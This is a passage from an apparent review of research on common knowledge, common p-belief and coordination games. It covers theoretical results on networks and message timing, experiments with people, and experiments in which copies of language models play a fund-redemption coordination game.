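Suppose the two agents changing their record format each test the new version every hour and see only their own results. If the new version works, 50% of tests give warnings, and the agents' results match 75% of the time. If it is faulty, 80% of tests give warnings. Each agent will eventually be almost certain whether the new version works.

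In *Common Learning*, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008) proved that if two agents each learn the truth from repeated tests, they also achieve "common learning", which means that for any p below 1, the truth eventually becomes common p-belief with probability at least p. The theorem requires a finite number of possible test results, and each round of tests must be independent of earlier rounds, given the facts. Within a round, the two agents' results can be related in any way.

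The difficulty is that an agent with an unusual run of results may expect the other agent's results to be unusual too. Suppose 55% of agent 1's first 1,000 tests gave warnings. If the two agents' results match as they do in an example from *Common Identification and Common Learning* (Cripps, 2024), agent 1 should expect that 52.5% of agent 2's tests gave warnings, and that agent 2 expects about 51% for agent 1. Each further level of belief is closer to the normal 50%.

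Consider the event that the new version works and both agents have had warnings in 45% to 55% of tests. An agent at the edge of this range is still about 97% sure that the other is inside it, so the event is roughly 0.97-evident. It happens more than 99% of the time when the new version works, which is easily enough for the high-risk version of the game. In a global game, by contrast, a player at the edge of a range thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other's signal is inside it.

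Common learning can fail if the theorem's conditions don't hold. In a preliminary draft of the paper, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2006) describe two agents who each learn the truth but whose signals resemble the message counts in the electronic mail game. One of them always thinks it at least 50% likely that the other has a lower count. This example needs infinitely many possible signals, but a variant works with only two that depend on earlier signals. In the variant, the agents are close to common knowledge most of the time, but eventually a message is lost and the shared belief collapses.

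Agents may also be unable to learn everything. Suppose four states are equally likely, and the new version works only in states 1 and 3. Agent 1's tests can't distinguish state 1 from state 2, and agent 2's can't distinguish state 1 from state 3. In state 3, both agents eventually know that the new version works. But agent 2 thinks the state may be 1, in which case agent 1 would think it may be 2, where the new version fails. Cripps shows that if every combination of the agents' signals is possible in every state, they commonly learn only whether the state is 4. In the high-risk version, they would normally keep waiting in state 3, however long they tested.

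### How expecting a message can prevent common learning

Communication can weaken shared belief. *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2010) gives an example in which agent 2 knows the facts from the start and agent 1 learns them at a random time. If agent 1 has a 10% chance of learning them in each period, then after 30 periods agent 2 is 96% sure that agent 1 knows. If agent 1 does know by then, the agents have common 0.96-belief without communicating.

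Now suppose agent 1 sends a message as soon as it finds out. The message always arrives, after one or two periods with equal probability, and doesn't include the date it was sent. With these numbers, the facts never become common p-belief for any p above 0.53, even long after the message arrives. So agents in the high-risk version can never act together.

To see why, suppose agent 1 finds out in period 5 and the message arrives in period 7. Agent 2 thinks there is a 47% chance that agent 1 sent it in period 6. If agent 1 had sent it in period 6, it would think the message equally likely to arrive in period 7 or 8. If the message arrived in period 8, agent 2 would think agent 1 might have sent it in period 7, and so on. This chain of possibilities eventually reaches the present, where agent 2 has heard nothing and thinks agent 1 probably hasn't found out.

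In the example of the message that took one or two seconds, uncertain timing ruled out only exact common knowledge. Here it also rules out a useful degree of common p-belief, because an agent that hasn't heard yet has reason to doubt that the other agent knows. Steiner and Stewart point out that expecting a message is enough to cause this problem, whether or not anyone sends one.

This requires the message to arrive quickly compared with the time agent 1 takes to find out. If the message can be lost, a long silence eventually stops being a reason for doubt, because a lost message becomes the more likely explanation. A channel that sometimes loses the message can therefore preserve common learning where a reliable one would destroy it.

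Including the send date in each message also preserves common learning if the agents exchange a limited number of messages and all of them arrive. If the agents keep confirming each other's messages without end, dates may not be enough. When very long delays are common enough, an agent still waiting for a reply can never become confident that its last message arrived.

### Acting with neighbours on a line

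In a large group, an agent may need only a few others to act with it. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study a version of the Act/Wait game played on a network. The payoffs are the same as before, but acting succeeds only if conditions are good and all the agent's neighbours act.

Good and bad conditions are equally likely. Each agent gets one private signal, which is correct with probability a, and then sees the signals of every agent within r steps of it. As r grows, all the agents become almost certain whether conditions are good or bad.

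What they need is network q-belief. An agent has it if everything on this list is true:

1. The agent q-believes that conditions are good.
2. The agent q-believes that conditions are good and that item 1 is true of each of its neighbours.
3. The agent q-believes that conditions are good and that item 2 is true of each of its neighbours, and so on.

Network q-belief is a weaker condition than common q-belief across the whole group, because at each level agents need to be confident only about their own neighbours. Like common p-belief, it has an equivalent definition in terms of self-sustaining events. In the equilibrium where the agents act most often, each acts exactly when it has network q-belief.

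Suppose the agents stand in a long line and each signal is 70% accurate. Each agent sees five signals, its own and those of the two nearest agents on each side. In the high-risk version, where q is 0.75, every agent waits.

| Good signals among the five | Chance that conditions are good | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 70% or less | 70% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 69% |

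An agent with three good signals isn't confident enough about the conditions, so it waits. An agent with four has at least one neighbour that sees only three of them, plus one signal that the agent can't see. Even in good conditions, that signal is bad 30% of the time, and the neighbour then waits. So an agent with four good signals waits too. An agent with five shares four of them with each neighbour, and faces the same risk with the neighbour's fifth signal.

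A larger r adds more rows to the table, but each neighbour still sees just one signal that the agent doesn't. With r = 1,000, an agent that sees 2,001 good signals is practically certain of the conditions and still waits. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that on a line, waiting is the only equilibrium for every r whenever q is greater than a. The proof resembles the induction in the electronic mail game, with steps along the line in place of messages.

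Low-risk agents can do better. With r = 100, suppose each agent acts if at least 121 of its 201 signals are good, which happens about 99.9% of the time in good conditions. When an agent acts, both its neighbours will too if the two signals just outside its view, one at each end, are good. The chance of this is 49%, well above the 25% the agent needs.

### Why a grid is different

On a two-dimensional grid, each agent has four neighbours, and neighbours' views differ by more signals as r grows. The table compares the two networks, with signals still 70% accurate. The last column gives the chance that, when conditions are good, fewer than 60% of the signals that a neighbour sees but the agent doesn't are good.

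| Network | Signals each agent sees | Signals only the neighbour sees | Chance that fewer than 60% of these are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, r = 10 | 21 | 1 | 30% |
| Line, r = 100 | 201 | 1 | 30% |
| Grid, r = 10 | 221 | 21 | 15% |
| Grid, r = 100 | 20,201 | 201 | 0.1% |

The average of 201 signals is easy to predict, even though any single unseen signal is still as unpredictable as before. An agent on the grid can therefore be confident that its neighbour's extra evidence is favourable too. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that, for any q below 1, network q-belief becomes almost certain in good conditions as r grows. High-risk agents can then act together.

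The proof needs more than a good overall count, because if an agent's bad signals were all on one side, agents further in that direction might see little else. Each agent therefore checks every region that it and some group of other agents could all see, and acts only if each sizeable region contains enough good signals. As r increases on the grid, the chance that a region is misleading shrinks much faster than the number of regions grows. However, this result is about large r. At r = 100, the proof allows for up to 1.6 billion regions, so a failure rate of 0.1% is far too high.

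The good result is also fragile. If a long enough line of agents were attached to the edge of a grid, the agents on the line would wait when q is greater than a. Waiting would then spread from neighbour to neighbour until everyone on the grid was waiting, because each agent needs all its neighbours to act.

A line can do better than a grid when agents only have to choose the same one of several equally good options, such as a side of the road. Rospuskova and colleagues describe related work on this problem by two of them and another author.

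### Which links a group needs

Michael Chwe studied groups in which people are unsure about each other's willingness to take part, rather than about outside conditions. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of participants, including herself, she needs in order to join. She learns her neighbours' thresholds and joins only if she is certain that enough others will.

Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999) compares two networks of four people, each with a threshold of three, meaning that she will act only if at least three people do, including herself. In the first network, the links form a square. Each person knows that she and her two neighbours would make a group of three, yet nobody acts. Person 1 doesn't know the threshold of person 3, who is opposite her. If it were five, their shared neighbour, person 2, would know of only two people willing to act in a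 group of three, and wouldn't act herself. Person 1 therefore can't be sure that person 2 will act.

The second network also has four links, but three of them form a triangle and the fourth connects the remaining person to one corner. The three people in the triangle know one another's thresholds and know that all three know them, so they act. Chwe (1996) concludes that such cliques, whose members all talk to each other, create the common knowledge that is sufficient, and in some sense necessary, for collective action.

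A larger group can coordinate without forming a single clique. In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe 2000), the smallest networks that are sufficient for coordination arrange people in stages, from initial adopters to late adopters. Through the links, people in each stage learn about the earlier stages and gain common knowledge among themselves.

The best arrangement of links depends on everybody's thresholds, and a small change in them can stop it from working. De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, finds an arrangement that works for any thresholds up to a known maximum. It has a core with as many people as the maximum threshold. Core members all talk to each other, and everyone else hears from every core member. With 30 people and a maximum threshold of five, this takes 145 one-way links, compared with 870 if everybody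 talks to everybody.

Overlapping views help in Chwe's model, whereas on the grid it helps that neighbours see many different signals. This is because the two models involve different kinds of uncertainty. People in Chwe's model need to be certain about particular individuals, and one unknown threshold can be decisive, while agents on the grid accept some risk and can rely on averages.

### When a large enough share is sufficient

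Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) argue in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* that common belief across a whole population and Chwe's cliques are both too demanding for many real networks. They propose factional belief, in which at least a share μ of the agents p-believe an event, at least a share μ p-believe that this is so, and so on.

In the main example, a large population considers a revolt. The people are arranged on a grid that wraps around at the edges, so everyone has four neighbours. Some people will never revolt. The others are willing types, who will revolt if they are at least 40% sure that half the population will join them. The country is equally likely to be in an anti-government state, where 80% of people are willing types, or a pro-government state, where 20% are. People see only their own type and their neighbours' types.

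A willing person with at least two willing neighbours is at least 80% sure that the state is anti-government. In that state, about 78% of the population are in this position. Burrell and Schoenebeck use a deliberately crude bound to show that each of these people can be at least 40% sure that half the population will revolt. In a very large population, their confidence would be close to 80% or higher, which would be enough even if the required confidence were 75%. Chwe's condition would fail here because the grid has no cliques of more than two people.

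The same people could also revolt if they stood in a ring and each saw only two neighbours. A willing person with one willing neighbour would be 80% sure of the anti-government state, in which about 77% of people would be willing and have at least one willing neighbour. A line of contacts is thus no obstacle when success depends on the share of the whole population that joins, because a few doubtful people don't change the outcome. In networks where nobody has too many neighbours, Burrell and Schoenebeck's algorithm for estimating the largest possible revolt needs only the number of neighbours each person has. As in the other models, a revolt is possible in equilibrium but not guaranteed.

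### Chains of agents that pass information along

A chain of AI agents that forward one another's findings resembles the line if each step fails unless the adjacent steps also go ahead. More forwarding then makes every agent surer of the facts without making it much surer that its neighbours will go ahead. The proof also covers finite chains, such as ten agents that each see four places in either direction, because the two at the ends have no signals in common. If each could see nine places, all ten would have the same signals and the problem would disappear.

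Both network results assume that agents share their signals honestly and that every signal from within r steps arrives. Honesty is plausible with Act/Wait payoffs, but less so if agents gain whenever others act, as in one version of the investment game. Both results also assume that agents know who sees what. Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018) note in *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks* that Chwe's model assumes this too, although people in large real networks usually know only their own part of the network.

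Whether errors are independent matters most for the grid. If all the agents are copies of one model, they may misread the evidence in the same way, and 201 extra signals may be worth little more than one. Shared errors would also make a neighbour's signals easier to predict. That could help even a line of agents act together, but it would also make them more likely to do so when conditions are bad.

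## Experiments with people

Game theory predicts that small gaps in shared belief can make joint action fail. In a two-player global game, people with very accurate private signals should settle on the risk-dominant outcome, even when both would gain more by taking the risk together. In the high-risk version of the electronic mail game, players should never act, however many messages arrive. Experiments suggest that most people don't follow this reasoning very far and often take risks that it rules out.

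### Public and private information about conditions

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compares public and private signals in a game modelled on speculative attacks against a currency. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

Each session had 15 players, who chose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid Y points if enough players chose it, and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number from 10 to 90, and in most sessions at least (80 − Y)/4 of the 15 players had to choose the risky option for it to pay. A higher Y therefore raised the reward and reduced the number of players needed, for example from nine at Y = 44 to five at Y = 60.

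In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each player saw a different random number within 10 of Y. Each player made 160 choices and saw the results after every ten. The table shows the value of Y at which players should switch to the risky option, and the value above which the risky option usually succeeded.

| | Safe option pays 20 | Safe option pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-dominant outcome | 20 | 50 |
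| Global game with these private signals | 42 | 66 |
| Global game with almost exact private signals | 44 | 64 |
| Observed with private information | 44 | 55 |
| Observed with public information | 40 | 53 |

Players' choices fitted a threshold strategy about 92% of the time. Public information moved the thresholds only slightly towards the payoff-dominant outcome. Across all versions of the game, it lowered them by an average of 2.45 points, which made success about 3 percentage points more likely. When the safe option paid 50, players were much bolder than the global game predicts, even with private information.

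Thresholds varied about as much between groups that saw Y as between groups with private information, even though public information allows several equilibria. When the safe option paid 20, for example, a group that saw Y could have settled on any threshold from 20 to 76. Within a group, success was slightly easier to predict when everyone saw Y.

Heinemann and colleagues found that they could explain people's choices with public information by assuming that each player acts as if every other player will independently take the risk with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.6 fits the games in the table well. When the safe option pays 50 and Y is 53, a player who takes the risk needs at least six of the other 14 to join. The chance of this is 94%, so the risky option is worth about 50 points, the same as the safe one, and the predicted threshold is 53. When the safe option pays 20, the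 predicted threshold is 41. Both are within a point of the thresholds observed in groups with public information.

In this experiment, raising the safe payment from 20 to 50 raised the thresholds by 11 or 12 points, though the global game predicts a rise of at least 20. Experience also affected the thresholds. Groups that started with a safe payment of 50 learned that they could coordinate close to the payoff-dominant outcome. When the payment then fell to 20, they used thresholds about five points lower than groups that had started at 20.

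An experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, which Heinemann and colleagues describe, supports the theory more directly. People again behaved much the same with public and private information, and in both cases they converged on the outcome that the global game selects. However, that outcome also gave players the best guaranteed payoff, so they could have reached it through caution alone, without reasoning about other people's signals.

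The assumption that every share of the other players, from none to all, is equally likely to act may predict people's choices better than the full theory of global games does. The two give the same predictions in symmetric games with two actions. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, used games with asymmetric players, where the predictions differ, and found that players' choices were closer to the best response under the simpler assumption.

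### More accurate signals made people bolder

In a global game, the accuracy of private signals should affect what players do. Szkup and Trevino's *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* tested this with 202 students in New York, who played in pairs for 50 rounds. A risky action cost 18 points and returned θ points if it succeeded. For θ between 0 and 100, it succeeded only if both players took it, so a player needed to believe that the other would take it with probability at least 18/θ. The payoff-dominant outcome was to take the risky action whenever θ was above 18, and the risk-dominant one was to take it whenever θ was above 36.

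The students saw θ with an error whose standard deviation was 0, 1, 10 or 20. The average θ was 50, which favoured taking the risk. A student with a poor signal should rely mainly on this average and use a low threshold. As signals improve, a student whose signal is at the threshold becomes less sure what the other will do, so the threshold should rise towards 36. Instead, the students' thresholds tended to fall as signals improved.

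| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed when players also reported their beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 | – |

The last column comes from separate groups, who estimated θ and the probability that their partner would take the risk. They estimated θ well, at least when signals were fairly accurate. But compared with the theory, they were too optimistic about their partner when signals were accurate and too pessimistic when signals were poor. They seem to have treated uncertainty about conditions as if it were uncertainty about the other person.

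With a threshold of 19.2, a player takes the risk when success requires 94% confidence. In theory, private signals can hardly support common p-belief above one half, however accurate they are. Yet the players' optimism was justified, because the probabilities they reported were close to how often their partners took the risk. In the main treatment with an error of 1, pairs earned an average of 34.5 points and would have earned 23.6 if they had followed the equilibrium.

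Playing with the same partner for 50 rounds could have encouraged trust, but Szkup and Trevino found similar thresholds when they changed partners every round. The groups that reported beliefs had only 16 to 22 people each, so the exact figures in the last column are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

### Messengers and loudspeakers

Psychologists have studied a more basic distinction between facts people learn separately and facts they learn together. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes a study by Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two co-authors on how people use common knowledge to coordinate. Their four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

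Participants read a story about a butcher and a baker, who can work separately for a certain profit or make hot dogs together. Hot dogs pay more on some days, but only if both merchants choose to make them. In one version, described in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016), working separately pays 1, making hot dogs together on a good day pays 1.1, and preparing for hot dogs alone pays nothing. A merchant who knows it is a good day can therefore expect to earn more from hot dogs only if they are more than 1/1.1, or about 91%, confident that the other merchant will choose them too.

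Every participant learned that it was a good day for hot dogs, but participants differed in what they learned about their partner. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in a database of replications, gives the results of a repeat of the study from 2019.

| Condition | What the participant learns | Chose to work together in the 2019 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | A messenger gives the price but can't say what the partner knows | 39% |
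| Secondary knowledge | The partner knows the price, but not that the participant knows it | 43% |
| Tertiary knowledge | The partner also knows that the participant knows the price, but not that the participant is aware of this | 55% |
| Common knowledge | A loudspeaker announces the price to both | 70% |

In the original study, the two middle conditions produced similar rates, well above the rate for private knowledge and well below the rate for the loudspeaker. The replication found the same order, but it had only about 60 people per condition, so a difference like the one between 43% and 55% could be due to chance. It analysed the answers of 247 people and excluded 345 others, which makes it hard to know how typical these rates are.

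A loudspeaker is easier to understand than a messenger who mentions some things and forgets others, so part of its advantage may come from simplicity. The payoffs made little difference in the original two-player experiments. This is surprising, because the payoffs in the version above favour working alone even after a public announcement. Someone whose partner joined 70% of the time would earn 0.77 on average by making hot dogs, compared with 1 by working alone.

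Common knowledge can encourage people to act, but it can also give them a reason to leave a task to someone else. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), by Thomas and colleagues, studies situations where someone needs help and any of several people could provide it. When the need was common knowledge, participants showed the classic bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to help if others could. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019), by De Freitas, Thomas and two co-authors, finds that people distinguish common knowledge from private or shared knowledge in many settings, including markets, innuendo, charity and moral condemnation.

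### Matching choices to common p-belief

People might treat common knowledge as a separate category or respond to degrees of shared belief. Krafft and colleagues used the butcher and baker data to compare four models of how people decide.

One model, based on the theory of common p-belief, finds the largest p for which the good price seems to a player to be common p-belief. The player acts only if this p is above the required confidence. To find p, the model starts with every possible state of the world and repeatedly removes states in which some player would be too doubtful. It stops when the player's own observations rule out every remaining state, and uses the value of p reached just before that.

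With a required confidence of 91%, this model's prediction is too extreme: people act only after the loudspeaker announcement. A variant called matched p-belief fits better. In this variant, a player who perceives common 0.5-belief acts half the time, whatever the required confidence. People often match probabilities like this in other decisions, even though it doesn't maximize their payoff.

Krafft and colleagues assume that the price is good on a quarter of days, and that someone who hasn't heard whether the messenger did something thinks it 50% likely. Matched p-belief then gives a rate of 25% with private knowledge, 50% in both middle conditions and 100% with the loudspeaker. In the secondary condition, the partner doubts whether the participant has heard the price. In the tertiary condition, the partner knows that the participant has heard it, but doubts whether the participant is aware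 that the partner knows. The extra layer of knowledge moves the 50% doubt up one level, but this doesn't change the rate because common p-belief is only as strong as its weakest level.

The other two models assume that people reason through a limited number of steps. They could not reproduce the equal rates in the middle conditions and still fit both extremes well. But the evidence for matched p-belief is only suggestive. Krafft and colleagues had four average rates to explain, chose some assumptions because they improved the fit, and had no separate data to test the result on. Matched p-belief also can't explain why 30% of people in the replication declined to cooperate after a public announcement, unless some of them doubted that their partner had heard it.

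### When no arrival time is early enough

In the butcher and baker story, participants read an explicit description of who knew what. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested what happens when people have to work this out themselves. Of their 802 participants, 680 came from an online labour market and the rest from university courses on artificial intelligence.

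In their game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between about 8:00 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen for coffee. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both receive a large penalty.

Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't be sure there is time for coffee, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early enough, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and be unsure. Each earlier arrival time adds one more level of knowledge about what the other knows, but none makes it common knowledge that both are early enough. Two players can therefore be certain of matching only if they always go to their offices.

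The online players started with $10 and played up to ten rounds. They also reported how certain they were that their colleague would make the same choice. A confident player lost 1 cent if the two met successfully in the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 for a mismatch. Two players who always went to their offices could therefore each keep $9.80. On average, players kept $2.36, and more than half lost everything.

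Most players tried to use a cut-off. They nearly always went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:30 or earlier, and did so about 90% of the time at 8:40 and 50% at 8:50. Almost half of all pairs that included someone arriving at 8:50 failed to match. Choosing an earlier cut-off doesn't help, because one pair of neighbouring arrival times always falls on either side of it. With six pairs of neighbouring times, players who share a cut-off have a one in six chance of a mismatch each round, and only a 16% chance of avoiding one for ten rounds. Players who had experienced a mismatch became less certain near the cut-off, but their choices hardly changed over the game.

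Afterwards, Bolander and colleagues asked what time the players could have agreed beforehand to treat as safe for going to the canteen. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly answered that there was no such time. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Some may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, but the answers about a safe time suggest a real mistake.

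The low earnings are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they seem. A mismatch hurts both players wherever they go, so a player needs to be only about 50% confident that the colleague will be in the canteen to choose it. For a player who arrives at 8:50, the colleague is equally likely to have arrived at 8:40, and probably be in the canteen, or to arrive at 9:00 and go to the office, so neither choice was much better given how everyone else played. A player who always went to the office would have done badly, because nearly everyone who arrived early went for coffee. To do better, the players needed a shared plan, but they could not communicate.

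Their certainty is harder to defend. Players were less certain at 8:50 than earlier, but still too certain for the risk they faced. They should have been about as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss, and reporting less certainty would have reduced the penalty for a mismatch.

To check that the coffee story wasn't misleading people, Bolander and colleagues gave 12 students a version with numbered cards. The researchers read the rules aloud to everyone, and a mismatch cost both players all the money they had earned. The students were more careful. With the card that corresponded to 8:50, they took the risk only about 20% of the time. Most still believed that some card was low enough to guarantee success.

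### How people recognize common knowledge

If people struggle with a few layers of belief, it's not obvious how they recognize common knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that people combine a limited ability to think about layers of belief with a sense that some events are public.

In one story, Edward and his neighbour Sally are talking in a shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts. On average, they were 88% certain that he thought there had been a crash. They were 76% certain that he had a thought with two layers, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", 74% certain for four layers and 73% for six.

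About three quarters of the decline came with the first two layers. If each further pair of layers had reduced certainty by the same proportion, it would have fallen to about 58% at six layers. The smaller actual decline suggests that people took the public event as a reason to accept all the layers, rather than working through them one at a time.

The participants then read a sentence with 18 layers, too many to expect anyone to follow. They chose which of three commentators they agreed with, one of whom thought that Edward and Sally shared the knowledge no matter how many layers the sentence had. In the public version, 63% agreed with this commentator. When Sally had only heard from her roommate about the crash and about Edward seeing it, 23% did. In a second study, which used animated videos, the figures were 90% for a public event and 18% for one that two people had each seen privately.

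People also saw shared knowledge where none existed. After the video in which each character watched privately, participants gave 30% to 36% certainty to layered beliefs that the character had no reason to hold. Two of the three researchers made this kind of mistake themselves when designing the studies, and the third caught it.

The studies were small, with 60 and 57 participants after exclusions, and they asked about fictional characters. They show what people think a public event justifies, but not how much they would stake on it. In the canteen game, where players had money to lose, most made a similar inference without a public event to support it.

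### Knowing who knows whom

Chwe's theory of networks predicts that people who need several others to join them will care whether those others know one another's intentions. Korkmaz and colleagues tested this by placing each of 165 people in a group with four computer programs that followed Chwe's theory. The participants did not know that the other members were programs.

Staying out paid 50. Joining paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing if they didn't, so joining was worthwhile only if a participant thought there was at least a one-third chance that enough others would join. Some participants needed one other person to join, while others needed three. Participants could see the requirements of the people they were linked to. In some versions, they could also see all the links in the group.

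Suppose a participant who needs three others to join has a link to each of the other four, but can't see whether they have links to each other. In theory, this participant should stay out. If the participant can see that everyone has a link to everyone else, the requirements are common knowledge and all five should join. In the experiment, between 59% and 79% joined in the first case and between 61% and 79% in the second, depending on the others' requirements. The extra information had no detectable effect on whether participants joined.

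Direct messages had a large effect. In some rounds, a participant needed one other player to join, but all four others were programs that needed three, so the programs would stay out. Without messages, 86% of participants in this position still joined. When the programs could announce that they would not take part, only 18% joined. The programs always told the truth, so this is weak evidence of how people would treat announcements from someone with a reason to mislead them. Participants also saw no results between rounds, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

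Unreliable individuals may matter less in large networks, where people often belong to several close-knit groups. Korkmaz and colleagues used their results to simulate participation in a high school and in a larger friendship network. Someone who would join with any one group 64% of the time would join with at least one of three groups 95% of the time. Participation in the simulations was therefore close to what Chwe's theory predicts for people who never hesitate.

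### Why publicity matters in some experiments more than others

The loudspeaker made a large difference to the butcher and the baker, but showing everyone the same number made little difference to the students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. This is probably because, even with private numbers, the students had important public information. The experimenters read the rules aloud, so every student knew that all the others had a number within 10 of the true one. A baker with only private knowledge did not know whether the butcher had heard any price.

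On this reading, people care a great deal about whether the others have been informed and whether everyone found out together, and much less about doubts that arise from small errors or a missing fourth layer of shared knowledge. This is an inference, because no single experiment here varied both kinds of doubt. There is also some evidence against it. Korkmaz and colleagues mention six experiments by Devetag, Hosni and Sillari in which two layers of shared knowledge sometimes led to coordination more often than common knowledge did.

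Practice may explain why payoffs mattered in one setting and hardly at all in the other. Students who made 160 choices could see the results of the risks they took, while readers of a story had to imagine them. But practice isn't always enough, since the canteen players kept losing money in the same way for up to 30 rounds.

Whether people are overconfident depends on who they are playing with. The pairs in New York expected more of each other than the theory allows, and they were right because their partners were equally bold. The people in the network experiment had similar expectations, but their partners were programs that followed the theory, so many of these people joined alone.

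A program that has to coordinate with people may therefore do better by predicting what they will actually do. Krafft and colleagues simulated a program that assumed its human partner used matched p-belief and chose its own best response to that. They compared it with two simpler programs, one that acted whenever it knew conditions were good and one that acted only if it knew that its partner knew this too. The first of these did well when the risk was low, and the second when it was high. The program that predicted its partner did well in both cases, and always playing safe beat it only when the risk was very high.

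## Experiments with AI agents

The most direct test of these theories on AI agents is *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. In it, AI investors play a game about withdrawing money from a fund. Under a range of conditions, either of two outcomes can sustain itself.

Fifty investors hold one share each. Twenty of them never sell. The other 30 are AI agents, which each choose whether to redeem their share (sell it back to the fund now) or stay. Redeeming pays 1. If W investors redeem, staying pays

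2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing, from 0 to 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so each redemption hurts the investors who stay.

Redeeming is best when θ is below 0.5, even if nobody else redeems, and staying is best when θ is above about 0.77, even if everyone else redeems. Between those values, "all stay" and "all redeem" are both equilibria, and "all stay" pays everyone more. At θ = 0.55, an investor should stay only if at most 13 of the other 29 investors redeem. At θ = 0.7, staying is best as long as at most 26 do.

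### Shared facts without a shared plan

In the main experiments, the investors were copies of DeepSeek R1-0528, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy got the same prompt in a separate call, with the temperature (the randomness setting) at zero. Another language model then classified each investor's beliefs about the others based on its reasoning.

When the prompt gave the exact value of θ, all the investors redeemed when it was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.77. Between those values, some redeemed and some stayed. At θ = 0.55, those who stayed expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Of those who redeemed, some expected the others to play safe, some thought each of the others was equally likely to stay or redeem, and some formed no view and chose the option with the better worst case. As θ rose, more investors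 expected the good outcome, but some still doubted it.

The investors split even though they understood the payoffs. In a version of the game with default risk, Anand and colleagues checked how many redemptions the investors thought would make staying and redeeming equally good. The average answer was almost exactly right at all 12 values of θ tested. But both outcomes were consistent with the facts, nothing in the prompt favoured either one, and the investors had no plan for choosing between them. Tiny numerical differences between calls were therefore enough to make copies of the same model reason differently.

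The prompt gave the value of θ but didn't say that the other investors had been given it too, so strictly speaking, the experiment didn't test common knowledge.

When a neutral prompt replaced the fund with "Action A" and "Action B", more investors expected the good outcome and fewer redeemed. Anand and colleagues suspect that talk of money makes the model more cautious. A version that told the story in ordinary language, without equations, gave much the same results as the original.

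Other models have split in a similar way. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), where GPT-5 was among the players, any attack immediately ended the game. Some agents attacked as a precaution, to rule out their worst outcome, while others held back because they didn't know how long the game would last.

### Private signals made the copies agree

In another version, each investor saw θ with a random error of up to 0.01 or up to 0.05, and the prompt explained how the errors arose. The theory of global games predicts that investors will redeem if the value they see is below a single threshold, about 0.57 with these payoffs. The R1 investors followed this prediction closely with both sizes of error.

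At θ = 0.55 with the larger error, all 30 agents reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off and tried to work out where it was. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, mainly because their signals differed. The theory predicts about 22 redemptions on average, so the results fit it less closely here than they did overall.

In the experiments with students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, success was slightly easier to predict when everyone saw the same number, but the copies of R1 behaved more predictably when their information was less exact. This may be because the prompt described the textbook set-up of a global game, which some copies explicitly recognized in their reasoning. A well-known solution can be a focal point for agents that have learned from the same textbooks, so the noise itself probably wasn't the reason. If the prompt was the reason, agents with noisy information and no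 tidy description of the noise might again make different choices. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement in that case but didn't test it.

Investors can also agree on a threshold and still miss the best outcome. At θ = 0.55, each would get 1.10 if all of them stayed. With 16 redemptions, those who stay get only 0.97. With the smaller error, every signal is below the threshold, so in theory all 30 redeem and get 1. At θ = 0.7, every signal is above the threshold and everyone can get 1.40. Private signals therefore mostly limit the failure, in which investors redeem although all would get more by staying, to θ between 0.5 and about 0.6, but make it more certain there. To do better at θ = 0.55, each investor would have to expect at least 16 of the other 29 to stay.

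### Agents that learn by trial and error

Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a simple method in which a program starts with no knowledge of the game and keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes experiments, less often as training goes on. After each of 500,000 rounds, the program moved its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff.

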